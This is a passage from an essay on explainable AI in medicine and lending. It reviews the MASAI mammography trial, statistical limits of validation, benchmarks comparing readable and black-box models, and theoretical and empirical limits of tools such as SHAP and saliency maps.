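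Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also recommend thorough testing, but mainly because they think current tools offer a false hope of explaining single decisions. The tools may still help a developer study a model's behaviour over many cases. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) defends explanations, but lists this gap between many cases and single decisions among the main criticisms of them. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, describe a program that highlights the parts of a breast scan that most influenced a high-risk result. Even if those parts look relevant, they give a doctor who disagrees with the result little reason to change her mind.

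Babic, Gerke and colleagues criticize after-the-fact explanations in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), though they accept that people can understand readable models. Like Rudin, they worry that a surrogate model's reasons may differ from the black box's, which would leave a doctor with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that she understands the black box better. A legal requirement to explain would also rule out models that are too irregular to imitate well, which may be the most accurate ones for images or genetic data. Babic and colleagues want regulators to examine how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to give clinical trials more weight for at least some high-risk devices. When they wrote, most AI devices had reached the US market by a route that doesn't usually require a trial.

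They make an exception for rationing. If a model's estimate of kidney damage is used to decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they would accept a less accurate model that people can read, because patients should know the rules in advance. A trial could measure how many lives each model saves, but it couldn't show that the rule was fair to the patients who went without. They would also let users check a model's output on altered inputs. This is close to the test that Huang and Grote propose for rejected applicants, so even these critics keep a form of counterfactual explanation.

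Some supporters of testing take the milder view that explanations are worth having only where they improve performance or trust. A hospital could then decide whether to include explanations by testing each model with and without them.

### When a doctor may believe a model she can't follow

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of when such belief is reasonable, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor may believe a model's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for this:

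- Verification and validation, in which developers compare the model's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or a quirk of how someone built it.
- The record of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- The judgment of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining a black box with another program only moves the problem, because someone would then have to explain that program. This is a fair objection to surrogate models, but it doesn't apply to a rule list like the one CORELS produced, which people can read without a second program. Durán and Jongsma are also not quite consistent about transparency. They present their theory as not requiring it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a model is reliable.

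Even a reliable prediction does not settle what to do. One example is a model that detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once because the infection can kill. Others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never have become ill. Both groups put safety first, and neither a more accurate model nor a better explanation of it would resolve their disagreement.

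*From understanding to justifying* applies the theory to forensic evidence. Under this theory, occasional errors are acceptable as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. That may satisfy a laboratory, but it gives a defendant no way to find out whether her case is one of the errors.

### A trial with 106,000 women

The best evidence for the outcomes-first position comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, the usual practice. In the other group, a neural network called Transpara first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist then read the examinations that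 scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The table adds the number of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and the detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

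| Result | With the software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

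The researchers decided in advance that the software would pass if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. It passed narrowly. The rate with the software was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that the software reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the trial did not establish this, because its results are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of 18%. The trial would have needed more than five times as many women for the same 12% difference to be statistically significant.

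The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it. The software group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer found afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found in a later screening round, and some might never have harmed anyone. The European panel thinks the software brought a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Comparing deaths would give more direct evidence but would take much longer.

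### What the software showed the radiologists

According to Lund University, the software in the MASAI trial gave radiologists a risk score and also marked suspicious findings on the mammogram. A mark shows a radiologist where to look, so she can judge the tissue herself, but it doesn't show why the network flagged it. The trial compared the whole arrangement with ordinary double reading, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the marks, the scores or how the work was divided.

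Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the software's results from the radiologists while they read the images. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than conventional reading when examinations above a set risk score went to a meeting of radiologists, even if neither reader had picked them out. This suggests that software can help even when the radiologists who first read the image get no explanation from it. MASAI supports the claim that hospitals can test such software properly more strongly than the claim that radiologists don't need its marks on the images.

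### How much a clean record proves

MASAI had 175 interval cancers to count. A safety assessor often worries about a failure so rare that it may never occur during testing, and a simple calculation gives the limit of what a clean record can prove. If a model fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

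p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n cases without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 cases without a failure, the limit is about 1 in 100. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure, or about 47,000 cases if one failure occurs.

These numbers hold only if each case is independent evidence. Ten scans of the same patient may all succeed or fail for the same reason, so 30,000 scans of 3,000 patients are weaker evidence than 30,000 scans of 30,000 patients. Someone must also know the right answer in every case, because a missed cancer that nobody ever diagnoses would be counted as a success.

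The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test, and an average can hide a high failure rate in a small group. Suppose 1% of patients have had an organ transplant. A test on 30,000 patients will include about 300 of them, so a perfect result shows only that the model fails for fewer than about 1 in 100 transplant patients. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take a test on 3 million patients, unless the testers recruited extra transplant patients.

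### Models and hospitals change

Aspirin stays the same from year to year, but software companies keep changing their models. The MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of Transpara. In a comparison on past mammograms, that version gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms for the rest. The change is probably an improvement, but both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, and the trial can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

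*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* points out that even tiny changes in the training data can produce a different model. A strict tester would therefore repeat the trial after every update, but MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to its final results.

The same model can also work better in one place than another. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments and whose reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

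In some fields, people never see the outcome they would need to check a decision. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so it can check its approvals but not most of its refusals. It could learn more by lending to a random sample of the people its model rejects, at the cost of some bad loans, but a court could hardly release a random sample of defendants whom a model rates as dangerous.

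### Accuracy and benefit

Hatherley and colleagues object that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. Doctors may misread its output or ignore it, and they are more likely to reject advice from a system they find opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand could then do more good, so Hatherley and colleagues argue that a prejudice for the most accurate black box might itself kill patients.

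The objection of Hatherley and colleagues counts against choosing a model by its accuracy alone, but London asks for trials that compare a model with standard care and measure results that matter to patients. If doctors ignored a black box, such a trial would find little or no benefit. If a readable model did better in trials than a more accurate black box, London would have to prefer the readable one. But hospitals often have accuracy figures and no trial, and then the objection is a good one.

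### What happened to Epic's sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model did much worse in independent tests than in the company's own. Epic replaced it with a boosted-tree model, which is harder to interpret. Wong and colleagues found the new model more accurate but still prone to false alerts. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before their study appeared. The study measured how well the model predicts sepsis, so it doesn't show whether the alerts save lives.

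This history partly supports London, since independent testing exposed the problem and a less readable model improved on the old one. But a doctor who saw antibiotics among the first version's inputs could have suspected immediately that some alerts would only repeat what her colleagues already knew. Hospitals couldn't work out what to fix from the poor test results alone.

### Testing that continues after release

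Supporters of testing respond to the problem of changing conditions with more testing. London would have regulators approve a model only for specified tasks, much as they approve a drug for specified medical conditions. Developers would look for the circumstances in which the model fails and check it on data from several places. Hospitals would keep auditing the model after they began using it.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* adds that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in a model's training data, as she might with the participants in a drug trial. She can do this without understanding the model, but only if the developer publishes a good description of the data. A company that withholds this description can therefore fail a standard that requires proof of good outcomes, as well as one that requires explanations.

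A hospital can also introduce a model in stages. It can first run the model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did with Epic's second version, then show alerts on a few wards, and extend them if the results are good. MASAI included an early check of this kind. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that after the first 80,033 women, radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.1 without it, while 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive. The difference in detection was not quite statistically significant, but it was enough to show that the software did not make radiologists find fewer cancers.

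Staged release limits how many people a bad model can harm, and auditing can catch gradual changes, such as a new scanner that shifts every score. Neither is much help with a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases, because a hospital may see it only after a patient has been hurt. A model that works can also spoil the data needed to audit it. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early enough to prevent sepsis, the alert will look false in the records. The hospital could avoid this by withholding alerts from a random group of patients, but that becomes harder to justify as it trusts the model more.

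## Does a readable model predict less well?

Some people say that a readable model always predicts less well than a black box, others say that the difference never matters, and others say that it depends on the data. London's complaint is that patients are harmed if readable models do predict less well.

Readable models are a subset of all models, so the best model of any kind must be at least as accurate as the best readable one. But the difference may be zero, and with limited data nobody can be sure of finding the best model. Restricting the choice to readable models can even improve predictions, because a simple model is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

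The best-known chart of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability comes from DARPA's announcement of its explainable AI programme. It shows deep learning as accurate but hard to explain, and decision trees as easier to explain but less accurate. Rudin points out that the chart has no data behind it and no scale on either axis. She also doubts that anyone could draw such a chart fairly, since it might compare a decision tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. A chart based on data would also need to measure interpretability, which *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) describes as hard to define and even harder to quantify.

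Rudin's own claim, that readable models usually match black boxes on well-prepared tables of meaningful features, is more moderate than "never".

### Additive models and boosted trees

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This is evidence against the claim that readable models always predict less well, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a particular lender would lose by using one.

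In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 data sets from earlier research, kept the 51 that represented real prediction tasks, and trained 16 kinds of model on them. One was the explainable boosting machine, the additive model built from boosted trees, with settings agreed with its developers. They report results for each data set.

They rank the models by Elo rating, a system from chess. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, the share of tables on which it should win is

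1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 points means winning on 91% of tables. After tuning, the additive model was rated 1236 and LightGBM, a popular version of boosted trees, was rated 1450, so LightGBM should win about 77% of the time. The additive model should beat a random forest (1150), which is also a black box, about 62% of the time, and a linear model (882) about 88% of the time. Each of these entries averages eight versions trained on different parts of the data, which makes even the additive model a little harder to read.

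Elo ratings count wins and ignore their size, so a lender also needs the results behind them. For yes-or-no tasks, these are ranking accuracies on the scale used earlier for the sepsis models. Turning them into wrong decisions takes some assumptions. Suppose the scores of the two groups, such as people who repay and people who don't, follow bell curves of equal width, and the lender sets its threshold so that it misjudges the same share of each group. Then

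wrong decisions per 1,000 = 1,000 × Φ(−Φ⁻¹(A) / √2)

where A is the ranking accuracy and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Around A = 0.80, a gap of 0.01 means about eight more wrong decisions per thousand. The table applies this to five of the tasks, with the wrong decisions per thousand in brackets. The last column is for TabICL, a neural network that its developers trained in advance on other tables.

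| Task | Linear model | Additive model | Boosted trees | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment on a home-equity credit line | 0.786 (288) | 0.799 (277) | 0.799 (277) | 0.800 (276) |
| Credit card default | 0.745 (321) | 0.783 (290) | 0.785 (288) | 0.788 (286) |
| Diabetes | 0.831 (249) | 0.839 (242) | 0.838 (243) | 0.837 (244) |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 0.887 (196) | 0.962 (105) | 0.955 (115) | 0.974 (85) |
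| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 0.735 (328) | 0.807 (270) | 0.844 (237) | 0.846 (236) |

For home-equity credit and diabetes, the additive model does not predict measurably worse. The diabetes results vary by more than 0.02 from one split of the data to another, so the order of the last three columns for diabetes doesn't show which model is better. For the coupons, the additive model makes 33 more wrong decisions per thousand than boosted trees, probably because a driver's answer depends on a combination of things, such as the kind of coupon, the time of day and who else is in the car.

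*The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes a trade-off for lenders, because tree ensembles often predict better than logistic regression. On the credit card data, boosted trees make 288 wrong decisions, the additive model 290, and the linear model 321. Nearly all of the gap between the linear model and the trees therefore comes from using straight lines, and a lender can close it by using the additive model's curves, which are still readable.

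The differences can be larger when the task is to predict a number. In predicting the noise of an aircraft wing section, the tuned additive model had a typical error of 1.96 decibels, compared with 1.48 for LightGBM and 1.11 for TabPFNv2, another pretrained network. Its error was 25% larger than LightGBM's on protein structure data, but slightly smaller on healthcare costs (4,500 against 4,525).

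Developers can also adapt additive models to a particular field. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) describes a model that gives each feature and each chosen pair of features its own small neural network. Developers can require the resulting curves to be smooth, or to only rise or only fall. Laub, Pho and Wong report that the model outperformed traditional and black-box methods in most comparisons. They designed the model themselves, though, and people tend to put more work into their own model than into the alternatives.

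### Shorter models

There is less evidence about the models that are easiest to read. TabArena includes no rule lists, point scores or small decision trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 readable methods, including small trees that a program can prove optimal, on 216 tabular datasets, but compared them only with each other.

In the 137 tasks of predicting a number, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best. Linear models did worst, so using them to represent readable models tends to overstate how much accuracy readable models lose. In the 79 yes-or-no tasks, most of the methods did about equally well, with no stable ranking. A hospital therefore can't look up the best readable method for such a task and has to try several. This takes computing time, because methods that search for a short model train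 much more slowly.

### Networks trained in advance on other tables

Most models for tabular data learn only from the user's own table. TabPFN, TabICL and similar networks learn in advance from a huge number of other tables. The user then gives the network past cases together with a new one, and it predicts the outcome of the new case without further training. Such a network is harder to follow than boosted trees, because each prediction depends on the past cases as well as on the network's weights.

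In 2025, TabPFNv2 could handle at most 10,000 training cases. Erickson and colleagues found that it beat the other models by a wide margin on the 33 tables that fitted its limits. Newer networks have since taken the lead on the whole benchmark. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that the top model is 998 points above XGBoost, another version of boosted trees, with default settings. With that lead, it should win on more than 99% of tables. The tuned additive model was about level with default XGBoost in the 2025 ranking, so it probably now loses to the leader on almost every table.

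The lead is smaller on a different benchmark, TabBench V2. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the latest pretrained networks win about 83% of their comparisons there on accuracy.

These are again counts of wins, which don't show how large the differences are. On the home-equity data, TabICL would make one fewer wrong decision per thousand than the additive model, and few lenders would give up a readable model for that. On the bankruptcy data, it would make 20 fewer per thousand, and a tuned TabPFNv2 about 30 fewer. A bank would have good reason to care about differences that large. Some of the researchers who built TabArena also develop networks that it ranks, including TabPFNv2 and TabICL. They disclose this and publish their code, so others can check the results.

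### Many models that fit nearly equally well

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and others, calls it "absolutely magical" that simple and accurate models exist for so many real data sets. Rudin's explanation relies on the Rashomon set, which the statistician Leo Breiman's work inspired and which takes its name from the film mentioned earlier. For a class F of models, it contains every model that is nearly as good as the best:

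{ f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(best model in F) + ε }

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the user would accept.

Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr argued that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. If every model in a class is close to a simple one, any large enough region of the class must contain a simple model. Nobody can examine every model in a complex class, so they suggest a rough check. If several very different methods perform about equally well, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for.

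In 2023 Semenova, Rudin and colleagues added an argument about noise, meaning the part of the outcome that the features can't predict. Noise makes a model's results vary more from one sample to the next, so complex models fit chance patterns in the training data. Developers notice this when they test on new cases, and switch to a simpler class of models, where good models tend to make up a larger share.

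A small calculation shows another way in which noise narrows the gaps. Suppose a share ρ of yes-or-no outcomes flips at random. A model's measured error then becomes

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × error without the noise

If two models have errors of 5% and 10%, and noise flips 30% of outcomes, their measured errors are 32% and 34%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to two. With ε set at three points, the noise brings the weaker model into the Rashomon set.

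### Where the argument fails

The true difference between the two models depends on where the noise comes from. If the outcomes themselves are unpredictable, the models differ by only 20 decisions per thousand. If the noise consists of mistakes in the records, the better model still gets 50 more patients per thousand right, but the measured difference is only 20. The sepsis labels contain such mistakes, since they miss patients whom nobody treated. These mistakes aren't random, so the formula wouldn't correctly estimate their effect.

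Predictions of re-arrest probably contain both kinds of noise, since people's behaviour is hard to predict and police don't catch every offender. This may be why CORELS and COMPAS performed about equally well. Laub and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison in which readable models predicted reoffending as well as black boxes did. A court can't tell from these near-ties whether crime is hard to predict or arrest records measure it poorly.

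The argument also assumes that every model in the larger class has a simple model close to it. An additive model with terms for single features and pairs of features can't represent an effect that depends on three features together, however noisy the data are. When the data have little noise, as in wind tunnel measurements of a wing section, small differences between models are real and a complex model can keep improving.

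Even if a simple model exists, someone has to find it, with a program like CORELS or RiskSLIM. The argument also concerns average accuracy, and two models in the Rashomon set can be equally accurate on average but disagree about one person, as the CORELS lists did about a 23-year-old with two prior offences.

### Images, sound and free text

Zapata Gonzalez claims that there need not be a trade-off between readability and accuracy, but only for tables, which he contrasts with images and natural language. Age means the same thing in every row of a table, while a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a curve for each pixel would be useless to a reader. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, but thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into the networks without losing accuracy.

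The prototype and concept networks described earlier come close to the accuracy of ordinary networks. When Chen, Li and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on bird photographs, it lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary networks of the same design. Combining several ProtoPNets brought the accuracy close to that of the best networks of the time, but a reader then has to compare several sets of prototypes.

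In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on photographs of birds and X-rays of knees. On the X-rays, the concept models did at least as well as an ordinary network. On the birds, the ordinary network was wrong about 17.5% of the time. A concept model was wrong about 20% of the time when the researchers trained its two stages together, and 24% when they trained them separately. Some of the accuracy gained by training the stages together may come from concepts that no longer quite match their labels.

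These figures come from a few data sets and older networks, and the models they describe are only partly readable. There is even less evidence for sound and free text. People or a program can first turn the raw material into meaningful features, which a readable model then uses. The seizure score does this with brain recordings.

### The New York power grid

Rudin's main example of readability improving accuracy comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. The messy records included free-text fault reports, accounts for cables going back to the 1890s, and results from a new programme of manhole inspections. When the team ran different algorithms on a fixed version of the data, performance differed by at most 1%.

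The larger gains came from reading the models and reworking the data. The team found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were created, corrected them and retrained the models. Rudin says this improved performance significantly, though she gives no figure. She also says the most accurate models in the end were short ones with meaningful features. She concludes that comparisons on fixed data leave out the main benefit of a readable model.

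Benchmarks do leave this out. Erickson and colleagues test models on the tables as they stand, and acknowledge that better features could change the ranking. But one project with no comparison group can't show how much of the gain came from readable models. Another team might have found some of the same errors by running SHAP or permutation importance on a black box, much as Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find that their classifier relied on message headers. A black box trained on the corrected data might also have improved just as much.

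The New York approach seems most likely to work where the records are messy, people who know the field can spot an odd result, and the team has time to correct the data. Many hospital and court records fit that description. But a hospital that buys a finished model often can't retrain it, so staff who notice a suspicious weight would have to report it and wait for the supplier to act. Where an instrument records a few well-understood quantities, the data may need little correction.

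### A comparison for one hospital or lender

A general benchmark can't settle whether a readable model predicts less well in a particular use. A hospital choosing a sepsis model, for example, could ask one team to build the best readable model and another to build the best black box. Both teams would get the same records and the same amount of time, including time to rework the features, and could use any tools to look for errors. This comparison would also test the lesson Rudin draws from New York.

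The hospital should then test both models on patients admitted after the training data end, and preferably on patients from another hospital too. TabArena can't replace this test, because it includes only tables for which a random split into training and test cases makes sense. Staff should check a sample of the recorded outcomes by hand, since errors in them can hide a real difference between the models. They should also count missed cases and false alarms separately, at the threshold the hospital would use, because a missed case of sepsis usually does more harm than an unnecessary check.

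Both models would score the same patients, so only the patients on whom exactly one model is right affect the difference in accuracy. If these make up a share d of n independent cases, the 95% margin of error for a small difference is about

1.96 × √(d / n)

Suppose d is 10%. Measuring the difference to within 10 decisions per thousand takes about 3,800 patients, and measuring it to within 2 takes about 96,000. Missed cases of sepsis are a small part of the total, so comparing them precisely would take even more patients.

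The hospital therefore needs to decide in advance how large a loss of accuracy it would accept for a readable model, as the MASAI researchers did for interval cancers. If the results rule out a larger loss, it can choose the readable model. If the results are compatible with both no loss and an unacceptable one, it needs data from more patients before it can call the two models equally accurate.

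## Do explanations report what the model computes?

A bank that uses a black-box model because it predicts better will often explain its decisions with a tool such as SHAP. But two models can get the same SHAP explanation and still treat the same applicant differently. For the two models below, taken from the earlier SHAP example, suppose a high score means high risk, feature A is an outstanding debt, and feature B is a recent missed payment.

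| | Interaction model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 10 | 10 |
| Score with the debt only | 30 | 50 |
| Score with the missed payment only | 40 | 60 |
| Score with both | 100 | 100 |
| SHAP attribution of the debt | 40 | 40 |
| SHAP attribution of the missed payment | 50 | 50 |

The bank rejects anyone who scores above 50, so it rejects an applicant with both problems under either model. If she pays off the debt, her score falls to 40 under the interaction model and she gets the loan. Her score falls only to 60 under the additive model, so the bank rejects her again.

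The SHAP values are correct averages over the two orders in which the features can be added, but the applicant wants to know the effect of one particular step, which the average doesn't show. Her score without the debt could be anything, and the debt's attribution would still be +40, as long as the debt alone scored 10 points less than the missed payment alone. If her score without the debt were 110, for example, paying off the debt would harm her.

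Günther and colleagues point out that SHAP gives one equation per feature, while the unknowns are the model's average scores for every incomplete set of features. There are too few equations to determine the unknowns, and the shortfall grows with the number of features. Two features give two equations and three unknowns, while 20 features give 20 equations and 1,048,575 unknowns.

### Which models an explanation rules out

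In a paper later titled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther and colleagues judge an explanation by the models it rules out. They start with all the models the reader thinks possible, such as every decision tree with at most three levels of questions. The prediction narrows this set to the models that give the same answer for this case. The explanation narrows it again, to those that would also get the same explanation. The explanation is informative, in the sense used earlier for counterfactuals, if the second narrowing makes the set less complex.

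Their measure of complexity is the Rademacher complexity:

R = average of [ largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) among models f in the set ]

To calculate R, we draw n random cases, label each one +1 or −1 by coin toss (σᵢ), and find the model whose outputs match the labels best. R is the average of that best match over many draws. If outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the set always contains a perfect match, R is 1. If only one model is left, R is 0, because the random labels agree with its outputs as often as they disagree.

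Linear models are the most favourable case under this definition. The gradient lists the slopes, which describe how the output changes with each feature. Together, the gradient and the prediction identify a linear model completely, so R drops to 0.

An explanation can be faithful without being informative. "The model's output was 0.7" is a perfectly faithful account of a prediction of 0.7, but it adds no information beyond the prediction itself.

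When the set of possible models is very large, the common tools fail the test:

- Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. Someone could alter such a function in a tiny region around one patient to produce any slope there, and leave the predictions for everyone else unchanged.
- SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A patient's SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on predictions for points that share at least one exact feature value with her. A deep enough tree can put other patients in regions too small to contain such points, so their predictions could be anything.
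- Anchors with a precision below 100% are uninformative for the same trees, since the exceptions could include any particular patient.
- Counterfactuals are uninformative if they only point to some case with a different result.

The SHAP result also holds for additive models whose curves are trees of any depth, even though SHAP recovers each curve's contribution exactly. If a curve can jump anywhere, its height at a pulse of 121 cannot be predicted from its height at 120.

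Extra guarantees about the model make the explanations informative again. For gradients, known limits on the slopes and on how fast they change are enough. For SHAP, a known maximum depth is enough. An anchor with 100% precision is informative about any model because the model gives the same prediction for every input the anchor covers.

A counterfactual is also informative if it is certain to be the nearest. In the earlier loan example, the nearest counterfactual was £5,000 less debt, at a distance of 1. An applicant therefore knows that every smaller change will fail, including £4,000 more income combined with £2,000 less debt, at a distance of 0.9. Günther and colleagues warn that practical software searches for a nearby counterfactual and can't guarantee that it has found the nearest.

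How much these theorems matter depends on what people already know about the model, and nobody thinks a hospital's model could be just any tree. A boosted model with 500 trees of six levels each can be rewritten as one tree with at most 3,000 levels, so SHAP is informative about it. But the proof relies on samples with at least as many cases as the tree could have end points, which here is 2³⁰⁰⁰, so SHAP might still rule out almost nothing. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation carries, but they find it hard to imagine using current tools for audits or other high-risk purposes unless the developer also shows that the model is simple or the explanation is stable.

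### Would a higher value raise the score?

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can tell from an attribution how the prediction would change if one feature changed a little.

Sepsis can cause either a fever or an abnormally low temperature, so a model's curve relating temperature to estimated risk may be U-shaped. Suppose the model is additive and the curve is 0.5 above its average at both 35.5 °C and 39.5 °C. SHAP then gives temperature an attribution of 0.5 for a patient at either reading. But a slightly higher temperature would lower the estimated risk for the colder patient and raise it for the feverish one. A doctor could see this from the curve but not from the attribution, which only compares the patient with the average.

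Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Complete is another word for the local accuracy described earlier, with the average prediction as the starting score. Linear means that when a model simply adds up separate curves, each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up slopes along a path from a baseline case to the real one. For any attribution and any behaviour of the model close to the patient, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. It follows that

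chance of correctly answering "rises" + chance of correctly answering "falls" ≤ 1

where each chance is for the least favourable model of that kind. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, which is just as good.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously, that some baseline cases lie outside the neighbourhood around the patient, and that the possible models include ones that can behave in any way inside that neighbourhood and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to meet the last condition, but linear models are not, and for them SHAP does show the direction of the feature's effect.

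Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average across models, because training may rarely produce the one least favourable to SHAP. For models of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a bell curve, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time under the conditions they set.

They then tested real networks, training ten on each of eight data sets and changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether attributions showed if the output was sensitive to the feature at all, and which direction of change would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, probably because they, like the tests, are based on small changes. On images, no method clearly beat guessing, but the features were single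 pixels, and few doctors would ask how changing one pixel affects the output.

The remedy they suggest is to ask the model directly. For the loan applicant, one run without the debt gives 40 or 60 and settles the matter. A continuous feature needs more runs, because the model may react only within a narrow range. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of the feature. The chance that n random tests within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε is then

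1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance. Varying ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs to give a chance of over 90%. The user also has to know L, which again guarantees that the model is fairly simple.

### Heat maps and random weights

At a minimum, an explanation should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this for heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. In one test, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. In another, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can memorise without learning anything that applies to new images. A heat map that looks the same after either change can't show what the original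 network had learned.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, the method clinicians have evaluated most often, passed the randomization test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same picture no matter how much of the network was random. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible even though the signed values no longer matched the originals.

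Some of these heat maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network. A heat map may therefore convince a doctor simply because it outlines the organ she would have looked at anyway.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result of such a test, which compares maps from a trained network and a random one, depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so the researchers knew which object a correct map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures. When a photograph has only one prominent object, both networks may produce a map of that object, so failing the original test doesn't prove that a method is useless.

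Passing such a test doesn't prove much either. Rudin shows that one photograph's heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Each map may correctly mark the pixels that affected its score, but neither shows how the network used them. She also criticises researchers for usually showing only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

### The disagreement problem

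Explanation tools often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with such tools. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly ignored differences in the size of the numbers assigned to features, but worried when methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs.

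The researchers turned these complaints into measures of agreement between methods. Suppose one method attributes a refusal to debt (+), missed payments (+) and age (−), in that order, while another attributes it to debt (+), age (+) and missed payments (+). The methods agree on all of the top three features, two of the three signs, and one of the three positions.

The study compared six explanation methods on several models and kinds of data. For a network trained to reproduce whether COMPAS rated a defendant as high or low risk, agreement on the top five features was relatively high. But there were only seven features, so two random choices of five would overlap by 71% on average. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse on credit data with 20 features and worse still on news articles. On photographs, LIME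 and Kernel SHAP ranked patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, while the rankings of single pixels by two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001.

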